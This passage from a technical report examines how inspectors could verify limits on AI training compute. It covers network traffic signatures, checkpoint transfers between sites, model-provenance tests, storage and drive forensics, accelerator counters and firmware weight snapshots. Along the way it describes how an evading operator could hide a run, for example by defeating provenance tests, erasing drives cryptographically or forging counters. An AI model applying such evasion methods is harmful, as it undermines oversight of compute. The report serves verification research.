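The totals would also be weak evidence against a claim of ten separate runs. With 5,000 accelerators and nine copies of the same model, each accelerator would send about 6.9 GB per iteration instead of 7.7 GB. The links between the ten groups would show the difference more clearly, because separate runs would leave them almost idle.

### Inference with heavy traffic, training with little

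Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts, called experts. When the experts sit on different machines, serving the model produces a lot of internal traffic. For example, a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers might send 7,000 numbers per token to each of eight experts on other machines in each layer, and receive as many back. At two bytes per number, that is about 13 MB per token. An accelerator that processes 1,000 tokens per second would send about 13 GB per second, 17 times the example run's average gradient traffic.

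An inspector who looked only at the total traffic through each port could mistake serving a model for training one. The traffic's route is more informative, because serving traffic stays within the group of machines that shares one copy of the model, whereas training sends gradients between all the copies. Large networks have lower switches that join neighboring machines and upper switches that join the lower ones. Heavy, simultaneous traffic through the upper switches across the whole cluster would suggest training. To recognize this pattern, the inspector needs the cabling plan and a list of which machines worked together, perhaps from the job records.

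Training can also use much less network traffic than usual. In DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections, each copy of the model trains separately for many iterations before the copies exchange their accumulated changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the copies exchange changes every 500 iterations, total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still stood out as bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second, far above the traffic rate of inference.

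If the example run used the same schedule, each accelerator would exchange 7.7 GB with the other copies every 83 minutes. A five-minute reading that contained an exchange would average about 26 MB per second, and readings between exchanges would contain almost no traffic between copies. Over 90 days, the pattern would repeat about 1,560 times. But one successful test on two machines does not show that a trillion-parameter model would train well this way, or that future methods would produce bursts this large.

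DiLoCo would also let two distant sites train together. Every 83 minutes, each site would have to send the other about 2 TB, an average of 3.2 gigabits per second. An ordinary link between data centers could easily carry that, but the carrier's readings would contain regular peaks in both directions for weeks.

Reinforcement learning may leave a different pattern. Accelerators that only make attempts at tasks exchange no gradients, but they need new weights whenever training has improved the model. If a group of 32 accelerators reloads the 2 TB of weights every ten minutes, each one receives about 60 GB each time. A group that serves customers would probably load a new model only every few weeks. Frequent one-way loading could therefore reveal that apparent inference was part of training. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they doubt that bandwidth limits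 would reliably prevent it.

### Joining the two halves of variant B

To continue the run elsewhere, the operator has to move a 14 TB checkpoint to the second site. A 100-gigabit link can carry it in about 19 minutes. The next table lists evidence that could connect the sites and how an honest operator might explain it.

| Evidence | What would match | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
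| Electricity | load falls at one site and rises at the other within days | customer traffic moved |
| Carrier records | about 14 TB travels to the second site between those dates | routine backup |
| Shipping and access logs | drives or an engineer leave one site and reach the other | hardware exchange |
| Software and accounts | same training program, project name and budget | one company, two projects |
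| Training records | the second site continues the first site's iteration count and data order | copied settings or test files |
| Checkpoint fingerprint | both sites held an identical file | backup that nobody trained further |

The carrier's invoice would probably not reveal the transfer. Carriers commonly charge for the 95th percentile of five-minute traffic readings, so they ignore the busiest 36 hours of a 30-day month, and sending the checkpoint would affect only four or five readings. An inspector therefore needs the readings themselves, and flow records if she wants to know where the data went. Even a carrier that records only one packet in 1,000 would record more than nine million packets from the transfer. But if the company leases its own fiber between the sites, the carrier may have no traffic records.

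The size of a transfer can suggest its purpose. A finished model sent to another site for serving takes up about 2 TB, because serving doesn't require the optimizer's working numbers. A 14 TB transfer looks more like preparation for further training, or a backup in case of fire. To continue the run, the second site would also have to receive the remaining training data, unless it already had a copy. At four bytes per token, the 13 trillion tokens for the second half of the run would take up about 52 TB, nearly four times as much as the checkpoint.

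A lack of network traffic doesn't rule out a transfer between sites, because 14 TB fits on one large hard disk. The evidence would then be a courier's receipt, a badge record or camera footage from the loading dock. A courier keeps its own records outside the operator's company, but an employee carrying the disk in a bag would leave only the operator's own access logs and perhaps a plane ticket.

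Events that happen close together at two sites are weaker evidence of a shared run than they may look. If the second site starts a large job about once a month anyway, the chance of one starting in a given three-day period is about 10%. If large file transfers between the sites happen once a week, the chance of one in the same period is about 35%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3%, but the real chance of both is higher because the events are related. A company that opens a new cluster for honest reasons also copies files to it.

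Evidence from the files themselves is stronger. Storage and transfer software often computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If the first site logged the hash of its last checkpoint and the second site logged the same hash three days later, both almost certainly held the same file. A job record that named this file as its starting point would directly connect the two halves of the run. But the operator controls both logs, so the inspector would hope to find the hash in a backup company's records too.

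Monitoring equipment could make this kind of match routine. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps that give inspectors signed hashes of the traffic while the operator keeps the data. An inspector could later pick a record, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for analysis in a secure facility, a check that ordinary counters cannot support.

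The wording of an agreement affects how much of this the inspector has to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses a proposed treaty that treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Two sites with a 100-gigabit link could meet that definition, but sites that exchange data only by courier might not. A limit on the run's total computing, wherever it takes place, would cover both cases.

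MIRI mainly considers a more extreme case, in which an evader trains on tens of thousands of small, hidden groups of chips. It thinks inspecting one group might reveal links to the others, although encrypted connections and misleading traffic would make this harder. It also expects some of the many technicians to report the operation, but far fewer people would need to know about the move in variant B.

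### Testing whether two models share a history

If the inspector has a checkpoint from each site, she can compare the models directly. Training changes a model's weights gradually, so a later checkpoint still partly resembles an earlier one from the same run. Researchers have developed tests for this resemblance, mainly to identify copied models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models started independently. Each layer contains thousands of interchangeable units, so two runs that start from different random weights have no reason to develop similar units in the same positions. The test compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other, finds the best overall pairing, and checks how closely the paired units' positions agree. In a layer of 11,008 units, chance alone would pair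 only about one unit with the unit in the same position. The test combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models had started independently.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its ancestor's original training, an increase of 37.5%. In a separate check, the test did not falsely match two models trained on the same data from different random weights. It also confirmed that a leaked model from Mistral was related to Meta's Llama 2.

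Applying these results to Variant B would mean extrapolating, because a model from the end of the run has trained for as long at the second site as at the first. A checkpoint saved soon after the move would be easier to match.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method for testing whether two models are related. It multiplies weight matrices within each block of a model, removes a component that separately trained models also share, and compares what is left. Closely related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Two lightly modified descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which was trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336, while seven unrelated models of the same size scored no more than 0.0004. More training evidently weakens the resemblance, but CodeLlama was still easy to recognize as a relative of Llama 2.

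Deliberate changes to the weights can make these tests less reliable. Reordering a model's units defeats Zhu and colleagues' basic test, though they have a more robust version that also recognized models with a single layer retrained from scratch. Reordering does not change Thakur and Khoury's score, but their attack on a small model lowered the score to the level of unrelated models while reducing the model's performance by only 1.5%. A negative result would therefore not rule out a shared run.

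#### A common ancestor

The operator can also plausibly explain a positive result by saying that both sites started from last year's model, which was legal, and then trained it separately. The tests would correctly find the two models related in that case, but neither test shows which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

The same problem affects methods that identify a model's origin. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces models by preferences that depend on their initial random weights and remain detectable later in training. Two branches from one ancestor would share these preferences too. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to make finer distinctions, such as between models that share a base and models that only belong to the same series.

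Several checkpoints from the first site could help show whether its run continued at the second. If it did, the second site's model should resemble the last checkpoint most closely. If the two split earlier, the resemblance should peak at checkpoints near the split and decline for later ones. This follows from Thakur and Khoury's finding that the score falls as models become more distantly related, but they did not test it on checkpoints from a run that moved.

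An operator might refuse to hand over its weights for fear of theft. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) proposes detecting continued training by measuring how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer. The operator could disclose these measurements, a few hundred numbers in all, without disclosing the model, but the inspector would need a way to check that they came from the right file.

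#### Testing a model that the operator has released

An inspector without a checkpoint from the second site might still be able to test the finished model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models tend to retain recent training examples better than old ones. If the inspector knows the order in which the first site processed its data, she can check whether the finished model predicts the later examples better.

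The effect on any one example is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many of them. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of their number:

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

A correlation of 0.01 across a million examples would be about ten standard deviations from chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 modified models and got p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. They could still detect the order of the training data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but needed 256 million tokens of queries to do so. The second half of variant B has 13 trillion tokens, so the model's memory of that order might be much weaker.

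This test can counter the common-ancestor defense for variant B. Data the first site processed after the two models supposedly separated should have no effect on the second site's model. If that model reflects the order of the first site's last week of data, it probably continued from a checkpoint saved at the end of that week.

The conclusion depends on each run having its own random data order. If the company used the same shuffled dataset for several separate runs, all the resulting models could pass the test. In a related case, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a public model had apparently trained on a different version of a dataset from the one its documentation named. The inspector would have to check how the operator shuffled its data. She would also need a genuine record of the order, though part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, could be enough.

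Comparing what two models write is much less reliable. *TokenPrint* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.48 between separately trained models that had used identical data, but only 0.39 between models fine-tuned from the same base. By that measure, two separate, legitimate runs on the company's standard dataset could look more closely related than two models that share a base.

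## What remains on storage after a run's files are deleted?

Comparing models from two sites requires the model files, but an operator with something to hide would probably delete those first. Deletion may still leave copies of some files, lists of their names and sizes, and the drives' own records of their use.

### What a run writes

Checkpoints make up nearly all the data that the example run writes.

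| What the run writes | Size in the example | Where copies may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, stored as tokens | about 100 TB | original text, server caches |
| One checkpoint | 14 TB | backups, snapshots, test directories |
| All 4,320 checkpoints | about 60 PB | operators would normally delete most of them during the run |
| Weights exported for testing | 2 TB per copy | evaluation and serving machines |
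| System logs | about 750 GB | central log storage, backups |
| Caches and crash dumps | varies | each server's own drives |

A snapshot preserves a file system as it was at one moment. While the snapshot exists, the storage system can't reuse the space taken up by any file in it, even if a user has deleted the file. The example run writes 672 TB of checkpoints a day, so snapshots of the checkpoint directory would soon fill the storage, and operators have a good reason to exclude it. Backups of code, settings and logs take up almost no space by comparison. An inspector who searches the backups is therefore more likely to find the script that started the run than the model it produced.

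Storage systems also hold metadata, such as the names, sizes, dates and owners of files, and sometimes a log of who opened them. If each of the 512 accelerators that share a copy of the model saves its own part, one checkpoint is 512 files of about 27 GB each. The whole run then creates 2.2 million files, but a list of them at 500 bytes per entry is only about 1 GB. Deleting the files normally removes their entries from the live file system, but backup catalogs, access logs and old snapshots may still include them.

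Such a list could be very useful even without the files. Training software commonly puts the iteration number in a checkpoint's name. With ten-second iterations and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the numbers in the example increase by 180 each time and end at 777,600, so even a few surviving entries could show how far the run got. The file sizes give a rough idea of the model's size. A checkpoint totaling 14 TB suggests 1 trillion parameters if the software saves 14 bytes for each, or 1.2 trillion if it saves 12.

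Users can change file dates, so the dates need support from another source. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) covers 123 papers on obstructing digital forensics. Falsification was the most common subject, with 42 papers, and 15 papers dealt with attacks on file-system metadata.

### What deletion and erasure leave behind

When a user deletes a file, the file system usually just removes the file's entry and marks its space as free. On a hard disk, the data stay in place until something overwrites them. A solid-state drive has to erase a whole block of flash memory before it can write there again, so when a computer overwrites a file, the drive puts the new data in an empty place and erases the old data later. After a deletion, many systems also tell the drive which addresses are free, and it can then erase the data at a convenient time. Until it does, the old data may remain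 in the flash, although ordinary read commands no longer reach them.

The current US guidance on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. It refers readers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, for most technical details, but expands the advice on destroying encryption keys. The July 2025 public draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) divides the methods into clearing, purging and destroying.

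Clearing usually means overwriting every address that the user can reach. On a solid-state drive, this can miss data in the spare memory that the drive uses to replace worn cells and spread out wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory, of which the user can address 900 GB. With the same proportion of spare memory, 2,000 drives of 30 TB would have about 8.3 PB of it, enough for 590 of the example run's checkpoints.

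The inspector shouldn't expect to find any of the 590 checkpoints intact. The storage system would have scattered each one across many drives, and later writes would have replaced much of the old data. To read what was left, she would have to bypass each drive's controller, probably with the manufacturer's help. A few readable fragments would be a good result, and she would get none from an encrypted drive.

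Purging aims to defeat laboratory recovery while leaving the drive potentially reusable. It often relies on the drive's built-in erase commands, which can reach areas that ordinary writes can't, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. Destroying goes further and makes the drive unusable, for example by melting or burning it. The remaining traces are then mostly paperwork and the fact that a drive is missing or new.

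Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging that destroys the key instead of the data. Self-encrypting drives encrypt user data from the start, and the user can't turn this off. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is, and leaves only ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. An inspector should treat properly encrypted content as lost once every copy of the key is gone. The most she can learn from the ciphertext is that somebody had written to the drive.

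When deleted data that was encrypted can still be read, the reason is usually a mistake. A copy of the key may survive in a backup or with a third party that holds keys for emergencies. Somebody may have stored data before turning encryption on, or the encryption software may have left its key in an ordinary file. An inspector should therefore look for backups of the key server before spending weeks on the drives.

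Honest operators also erase drives, for instance when they return equipment or a customer leaves, so an erased drive is weak evidence of a violation. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend documenting each sanitization and provide a sample certificate. If an operator usually fills in these certificates but has none for 2,000 drives it erased in the week before an inspection, inspectors would have reason to ask why.

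### What the drives record about themselves

Most solid-state drives in data centers follow NVMe, a standard for communication between computers and drives. An NVMe drive keeps a health log with running totals of the data read and written, the hours it has been powered on and the times it has been switched on. These totals cover the life of the drive, so restarting the server doesn't reset them.

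A running total can't show when the writing happened, but some drives also keep a dated history. The base specification from the industry group NVM Express (2024) describes a persistent event log, which survives restarts and power loss. Drives that support this log store entries such as the following.

| Entry | What it contains | Possible use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Health snapshot | the health log's totals, at least once every 24 powered hours | shows how much data the drive wrote between snapshots |
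| Power-on or reset | time and total powered time since manufacture | dates restarts, or the move of a drive to another site |
| Clock change | old and new time | exposes altered dates |
| Format or sanitize | start, completion and settings of the erasure | dates the erasure |
| Namespace change | creation or deletion of a storage area, with its size | shows when the operator reorganized the drive |
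| Firmware update | old and new version | shows whether the drive's own software changed |

Each log also contains the drive's serial number, which the inspector can compare with the supplier's delivery papers.

An operator that uses the drive's own erase command normally creates a new, dated trace. If the drive supports both the command and the persistent event log, the specification requires it to log the start and completion of the erasure. But the specification also allows a sanitize operation to remove or change entries that could reveal user data, without specifying which. The completion entry is the most likely to survive because the drive writes it at the end.

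Drives also keep a separate sanitize status, which covers only the most recent operation. Debian's manual page *struct nvme_sanitize_log_page* lists fields such as progress, result and the expected duration of different methods, but no date. An inspector with only this record would know that somebody had erased the drive, but not when.

Some ways of removing data leave no erasure entry on the drive. Overwriting files through ordinary commands only increases the drive's count of total data written. Destroying an encryption key on a separate server doesn't involve the drive at all, so the inspector would have to look for that event in the server's records.

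The dates in the log depend on a clock that the host computer sets. An operator could set it wrongly, but the drive also counts the hours it has been powered on, which provides a check. If the log dates two restarts ten days apart but the count rises by 2,400 hours between them, the clock must be wrong, because ten days have only 240 hours.

How far back the history goes depends on the manufacturer. NVM Express recommends a log large enough for the drive's usable life, but the manufacturer decides which entries the drive deletes once the log is full. A long history needs little space, since a snapshot with its header takes up about 536 bytes and five years of daily snapshots come to about 1 MB. Drives may also leave out events that repeat too often, so a missing entry does not prove tampering.

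The inspector would have to find out which drives support the log before relying on it. The table of contents of the Open Compute Project's *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification*, a shared standard for data-center equipment, lists requirements for drive logs and a format for recording security activity in the persistent event log. Some large buyers evidently want these records, though for maintenance and security rather than arms control.

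Newer drives may provide more evidence of past use, but they may also make it easier to erase a run's files unnoticed. StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2025* (2025) reported that NVM Express announced version 2.3 of its base specification in August 2025. According to heise online's *New NVMe specifications for AI, cloud, enterprise and client applications*, the new version lets a host track a drive's power consumption over the device's life, which could help test a claim that the drive sat unused. It also lets the host sanitize part of a drive, whereas the command previously applied to the whole device. An operator could then erase the checkpoints and leave other users' data in place, causing less noticeable disruption.

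### How much the example run writes to each drive

The run's checkpoints come to

48 per day × 90 days × 14 TB = 60,480 TB, or about 60 PB.

Suppose the site has 2,000 drives of 30 TB each, which also hold about 60 PB in total. Each drive then receives about 30 TB over the whole run, enough to fill it once. A drive built to withstand one full write a day for five years could take 1,825 full writes, so the run would use up about 0.05% of its life. Storing every checkpoint three times for safety would raise this to only 0.16%, so an inspector could learn almost nothing about this run from wear alone.

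She would learn more if the operator had concentrated the writing on a few drives. Twenty 30 TB drives can hold 42 checkpoints, enough for an operator that keeps only recent ones. Each drive would take about 3,000 TB of writes over the 90-day run, equivalent to filling it 100 times. That would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the drives held a rarely changed archive.

The servers' own drives might show an even more distinctive pattern, because some training software saves checkpoints there before copying them to shared storage. If only one of the 97 copies of the model did the saving, 64 machines would each write about 945 TB during the run, and the others would write much less. But many programs divide the saving among all the machines, in which case each would write about 10 TB and there would be no contrast.

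Even a small amount of data written to a drive can refute a claim that it was never used. If the operator says a drive stayed in its box after delivery, a total of 30 TB written and 2,160 powered-on hours contradicts that, unless the use occurred before delivery. The manufacturer's test records could show how much of it did.

The daily snapshots could be much more useful than the lifetime total. If checkpoint writes were spread evenly over the 2,000 drives, each drive's total would rise by about 336 GB a day. In variant A, this increase would stop for five days and then resume. In variant B, it would stop at the first site after 45 days and begin at the second a little later. A few dozen drives chosen at random should show nearly the same dates and amounts, so the inspector wouldn't need to read every drive.

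This use of the snapshots is an inference from the specification, and other data on the same drives could hide the pattern. The pattern also doesn't show that the work was training, since a company that serves models may write conversations, search indexes and temporary data at a steady rate. Still, an operator that claimed to be idle would have to explain why its storage received 672 TB of new data every day.

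### What a surviving checkpoint would prove

A complete checkpoint would establish the size of the model, since the inspector could simply count the parameters. It would also show that somebody had been training the model. In the example, each parameter takes up 14 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the working copy;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimizer calculates from recent gradients.

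An operator that claimed to be running inference would need only the working copy. Its only ordinary reason to keep the other 12 TB would be as a backup of earlier training.

The inspector can learn little from the running averages about how long training lasted, because they give most weight to recent iterations. She needs the iteration count, which checkpoints usually include, and can convert it into FLOP in the same way as an experiment tracker's count. The conversion also requires the number of tokens per iteration, which may be in the checkpoint's settings or in the script that started the run.

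Anyone with access to the file can edit the count, so the inspector should test whether it is plausible. She could measure the model's error on ordinary text, since a model that had trained for only a tenth of the claimed time should do noticeably worse. She could also briefly resume training from the checkpoint on a few hundred trusted accelerators. If the optimizer's numbers were invented, the error would probably jump. Neither test would give an exact count.

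Just one of the 512 files could be enough for part of this, because it might contain its own number, the total number of files, the shapes of the model's layers and the iteration at which the software saved it. An engineer who copied a 27 GB file to a workstation to investigate a fault could have unintentionally kept a record of the whole model's size.

Two checkpoints with reliable dates would be far better than one. Suppose a backup company received them exactly 24 hours apart and their counts differ by 8,640 iterations. At 2.0×10^20 FLOP per iteration, the run was computing at

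(8,640 × 2.0×10^20) ÷ 86,400 seconds = 2.0×10^19 FLOP per second.

A group of 5,000 H100s can do at most about 4.9×10^18 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in 8-bit. The operator's claim of ten separate runs on 5,000 accelerators each would therefore not hold for this model. The same calculation would undermine a claim of low utilization, because it measures useful work directly. However, the calculation depends on dates, and the operator's own file dates would be too easy to change to be reliable.

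The inspector can't tell from a checkpoint alone where the model was trained. The company may have trained the model at another site, bought it or stolen it, and then copied the file to this building. To connect the checkpoint with these accelerators, the inspector would look for the file's hash or name in the job records, and for matching writes in the drives' histories.

The contents of a recovered checkpoint only loosely limit when training took place. If it contains information about an event in May 2026 that nobody could have predicted, some of the training happened after that event. The rest could have happened months earlier, before a prohibition took effect. A lack of recent information is even weaker evidence, since developers often train on old data. Comparing checkpoints can show that they share an ancestor, but not when or where they were trained.

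### What a paused run has to keep

To resume a paused run, the operator needs the same files it would need to move the run: the latest checkpoint, the code and the remaining training data. It could prepare the data again from the original text, so only the checkpoint would be expensive to replace.

The operator could keep only the 2 TB of working weights from the checkpoint and let the optimizer build up new averages after the restart, though the run would probably lose some progress. Without any copy of the weights, an operator that paused halfway through the example run would have to repeat the first 45 days of computing.

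An operator that says it has paused a run should therefore be able to produce a checkpoint, while one that says it has canceled the run and destroyed the model should not have one. The inspector can check the first claim much more easily, because a search of the data center can't rule out a copy of the checkpoint on a single drive in another country.

For an announced pause, the developer could give inspectors the checkpoint's hash and iteration count on the first day, then show them that it was loading the same file when training resumed. If the main run had secretly continued for five days, its newest checkpoint would be 43,200 iterations further along, and the developer would have to hide that file and show the old one. It could switch to the hidden file later, so inspectors would also need to check that iteration counts in the first checkpoints after the restart rose no faster than the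 declared accelerators could run them.

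## What do accelerators remember of their past use?

Accelerators keep fewer records of their past use than solid-state drives do. Most of their readings are lost when the machine restarts, but a few counts stay in permanent memory on the circuit board, and the transistors slow down slightly with use. Manufacturers did not design any of this for inspectors, but researchers have proposed records for future chips that would be more useful to inspectors.

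### Readings lost at a restart

During training, an accelerator's memory contains part of the model, which would be the best evidence on the chip. But the memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and later jobs overwrite them even if the power stays on. An inspector would have to arrive almost immediately after the run stopped to find anything there.

Monitoring programs read an Nvidia accelerator's built-in measurements through a software library called NVML. Nvidia's *Device Queries* lists more than a hundred of its functions, many of which return only a current value. For example, the figure for traffic between an accelerator and its host computer covers 20 milliseconds.

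The energy reading looks more promising because it is a running total. An H100 that drew its full 700 watts throughout the example run would add about 1,500 kWh to the total. However, the total covers only the time since the driver, the software that controls the accelerator, last reloaded, which happens whenever the machine restarts. An inspector could use the total only on machines that nobody had restarted since the run began, and would have to subtract the energy of any later work.

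The total may also be inaccurate at low power. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, reports that an idle GPU's total rose by 70 to 100 joules every five seconds, although its power readings implied a rise of 160 joules. This single report is weak evidence of the error under full load.

### Counts that survive a restart

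Nvidia's data-center boards have an InfoROM, a small flash memory for information such as the part number. On boards with an InfoROM, Nvidia's NVML library can report the total number of seconds the accelerator's driver has been loaded. This feature is recent, added between versions 590 and 595 of the library according to Nvidia's *Change Log*.

In the example run, each accelerator's count would rise by 7.8 million seconds, or 2,160 hours. Like a drive's powered-on hours, the count could refute a claim that the equipment had never been used. It could not refute the claim that the equipment was idle, because an idle accelerator usually has its driver loaded too. For the same reason, the count would probably not show the five-day pause in variant A. In variant B, it could help refute a claim that the operator switched on the second cluster only a week before the inspection, because 1,080 hours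 is more than six weeks.

Nvidia's description of this query does not cover who can reset the count or how often the accelerator saves it. It is also unclear whether the count on an older accelerator includes the years before the query existed.

The library also reports memory faults. Data-center accelerators store extra bits that let them correct small memory errors and detect larger ones. When a page (a small block of memory) keeps failing, older Nvidia GPUs retire it, meaning they stop using it. The A100 and later GPUs instead replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, which Nvidia calls remapping. In the next table, "unclear" marks points that Nvidia's descriptions of the queries don't specify.

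| Record | Survives a restart? | Who can reset it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy total | no | anyone who can reload the driver | energy since the last reload, for any kind of work |
| Time with driver loaded | apparently | unclear | how long the accelerator was available, including idle time |
| Memory errors since the driver loaded | no | anyone who can reload the driver | recent faults |
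| Memory errors over the device's life | yes | an administrator, at least on some models | weak evidence of operating time |
| Retired pages | yes | unclear | faults, with times |
| Remapped rows | yes | unclear | number of faults, without times |
| Fault records in a standard format | unclear | unclear | details of a fault, perhaps with a time |
| Past readings from links between GPUs | unclear | unclear | past activity or faults on the links |

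The fault records and link readings could be the most useful, but NVML gained access to them only recently, in versions 610 and 615 respectively. The link readings could show the exchange of gradients if they include traffic and go back for weeks, but they are useless for a past run if they go back only a few minutes.

AMD's accelerators can keep similar evidence. On some boards, AMD's open-source Linux driver stores a list of faulty memory pages in a separate permanent memory, and each entry has a field for the time. Administrators can use the driver to clear the list after testing.

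None of these records has strong protection against the operator. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that somebody with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress an accelerator's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. An inspector could avoid some forged readings by moving the board to her own computer, but she would still get a false number if the operator had changed the stored value. NVML can check the InfoROM's checksums, which reveal accidental damage. However, somebody who can rewrite the contents might also be able to write a matching checksum.

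Comparing many accelerators would make a reset easier to notice. If most boards from one delivery show 9,000 hours but 2,000 show fewer than 50, the operator should have repair or replacement records for those 2,000.

### Error counts as a rough clock

Memory errors accumulate as an accelerator operates, so their number is related to its hours of use. Suppose that an accelerator corrects one error per 1,000 hours on average (an invented rate). The example run would then add

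50,000 × 2,160 ÷ 1,000 = 108,000 errors.

If the errors are independent, chance would change this total by only about 330, or 0.3%. A cluster that had operated for a tenth of the time would have about 10,800 errors, so the two would be easy to tell apart. A single accelerator is much less informative because it would average only 2.2 errors over the run, and about one in nine accelerators would have none after 90 days of continuous work.

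Real accelerators also vary, and one with a weak memory cell may log thousands of errors while its neighbor logs none. If the standard deviation between accelerators were five times the average error count, the average over 50,000 of them would still be accurate to about 2% (5 ÷ √50,000), but the count from a single accelerator would be almost useless.

A larger sample does not help if the assumed error rate is wrong. Heat, altitude, the type of memory and how often software reads it can all affect the rate, and they affect the whole cluster together. If the inspector knows the rate only to within a factor of two, 108,000 errors could come from between 54 million and 216 million accelerator-hours. She would do better to measure the rate on accelerators of the same type at the same site whose past use is well documented. Even then she would learn only how long the cluster had operated, not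 whether it was training, since inference uses the memory too.

Dated faults could be more useful, because an error that the memory cannot correct usually stops the job. An inspector could compare the dates of retired pages with short drops in the power record, as she could with a supplier's fault reports. But the H100s in the example remap rows instead of retiring pages, and Nvidia's query for remapped rows returns no times.

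### Aging transistors

A transistor is a switch with a thin insulating layer. While it is on, voltage and heat gradually trap electric charge in or near that layer, so the transistor needs slightly more voltage to switch and the circuit becomes a little slower. Some of this change reverses when the voltage is off. Frequent switching also causes a different kind of damage.

Engineers have used this slowdown to catch recycled chips, which dishonest dealers remove from old equipment and sell as new. A typical sensor contains two ring oscillators, which are loops of transistors whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. One oscillator runs whenever the chip does, and the other runs only during measurements. Comparing their frequencies shows how much the first has aged and cancels most of the effect of temperature and manufacturing differences.

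Such sensors can be very precise. The Silicon Odometer, a test circuit that Kim, Persaud and Kim described in 2008, could resolve a frequency change of 0.02%. But it used transistors much larger than those in an H100, and measuring frequency precisely does not guarantee an accurate estimate of hours of use. It is unclear whether anyone has tested such a sensor on an AI accelerator. Nvidia's device queries include temperatures and clock speeds, but no measurement of aging.

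Aging is also fastest at the start, which makes a later run hard to detect. A common approximation is

slowdown = a × time^(1/6),

where a depends on the chip, its voltage and its temperature. Suppose that five years of continuous use slow a circuit by 5%. The first 90 days would then account for a slowdown of 3.0%. If the chip had already worked for a year, another 90 days would add only 0.14 percentage points. A sensor with a resolution of 0.02% could detect that change, but only if somebody had taken a reading before the run. Without an earlier reading, the inspector could probably tell a used chip from a new one, but could not tell whether it had worked for 12 months or 15.

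Even a precise measurement of a chip's aging would not show whether it had been used for training. Ninety days of inference at full load could age a chip as much as 90 days of training, and a hotter room could age it as much as extra weeks of work.

### Saved pieces of the model

A more direct approach is to have the accelerator save part of whatever model it is working on. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed doing this with the accelerator's firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. The firmware would interrupt the chip at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, and copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy and store the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip could sign the hash and send it to a server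 that the inspectors trust. The moments must be random so that the operator can't load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its settings, the order of its data and its intermediate checkpoints. An inspection would then have three steps:

1. The inspector reads the hashes on a sample of accelerators and checks the chips for tampering.
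2. The operator produces the saved weights that match each hash, and the transcript that led to them.
3. On computers that both sides trust, the two sides rerun short segments of the transcript and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

The third step allows a small difference because hardware noise prevents an exact repetition. It also takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. A single copy of the example run's model needs 512 accelerators. These would take about two days to repeat the half hour of training between two checkpoints, or 16 minutes to repeat one iteration. The inspector would never have to see the weights or data herself. The operator's main cost would be storing all 60 PB of checkpoints.

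At Shavit's rate, each accelerator would collect nine snapshots during the example run, and about 96% of accelerators would hold at least one taken after the run passed the limit. Nine 32-byte hashes would take only 288 bytes on the chip. The matching weights would take about 1.8 PB for the whole cluster, at 3.9 GB per snapshot.

#### After a pause or a move

If the operator in variant A had secretly continued training through the five-day pause, its accelerators would have logged about 25,000 hashes. Each accelerator would have a 39% chance of holding at least one of them. The inspector would need to know when the chip saved each hash, and a protected clock or the server that received the hash could provide that time. Alternatively, the inspector could read the hashes on the first day of an announced pause, and any new ones found later would date from after that reading.

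The transcripts could also link the two sites in variant B. Shavit anticipates that an operator might report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. He proposes requiring every run to start from random numbers that a known program generates from a short seed. The second site's run starts from a half-trained model, which no short seed could produce, so the operator would have to disclose the first half. An honest developer that continued training an older model would also need to provide that model's history, which could be difficult if the model predates the agreement.

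#### Would the snapshots be reliable?

The operator could try to install firmware that does not save snapshots. Shavit would have the chip accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and he notes that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining. The chip would also have to reject older signed versions that lack the logging function. To stop the operator from updating the firmware only just before an inspection, the chip would have to prove remotely, at an earlier date, that it was running the new version.

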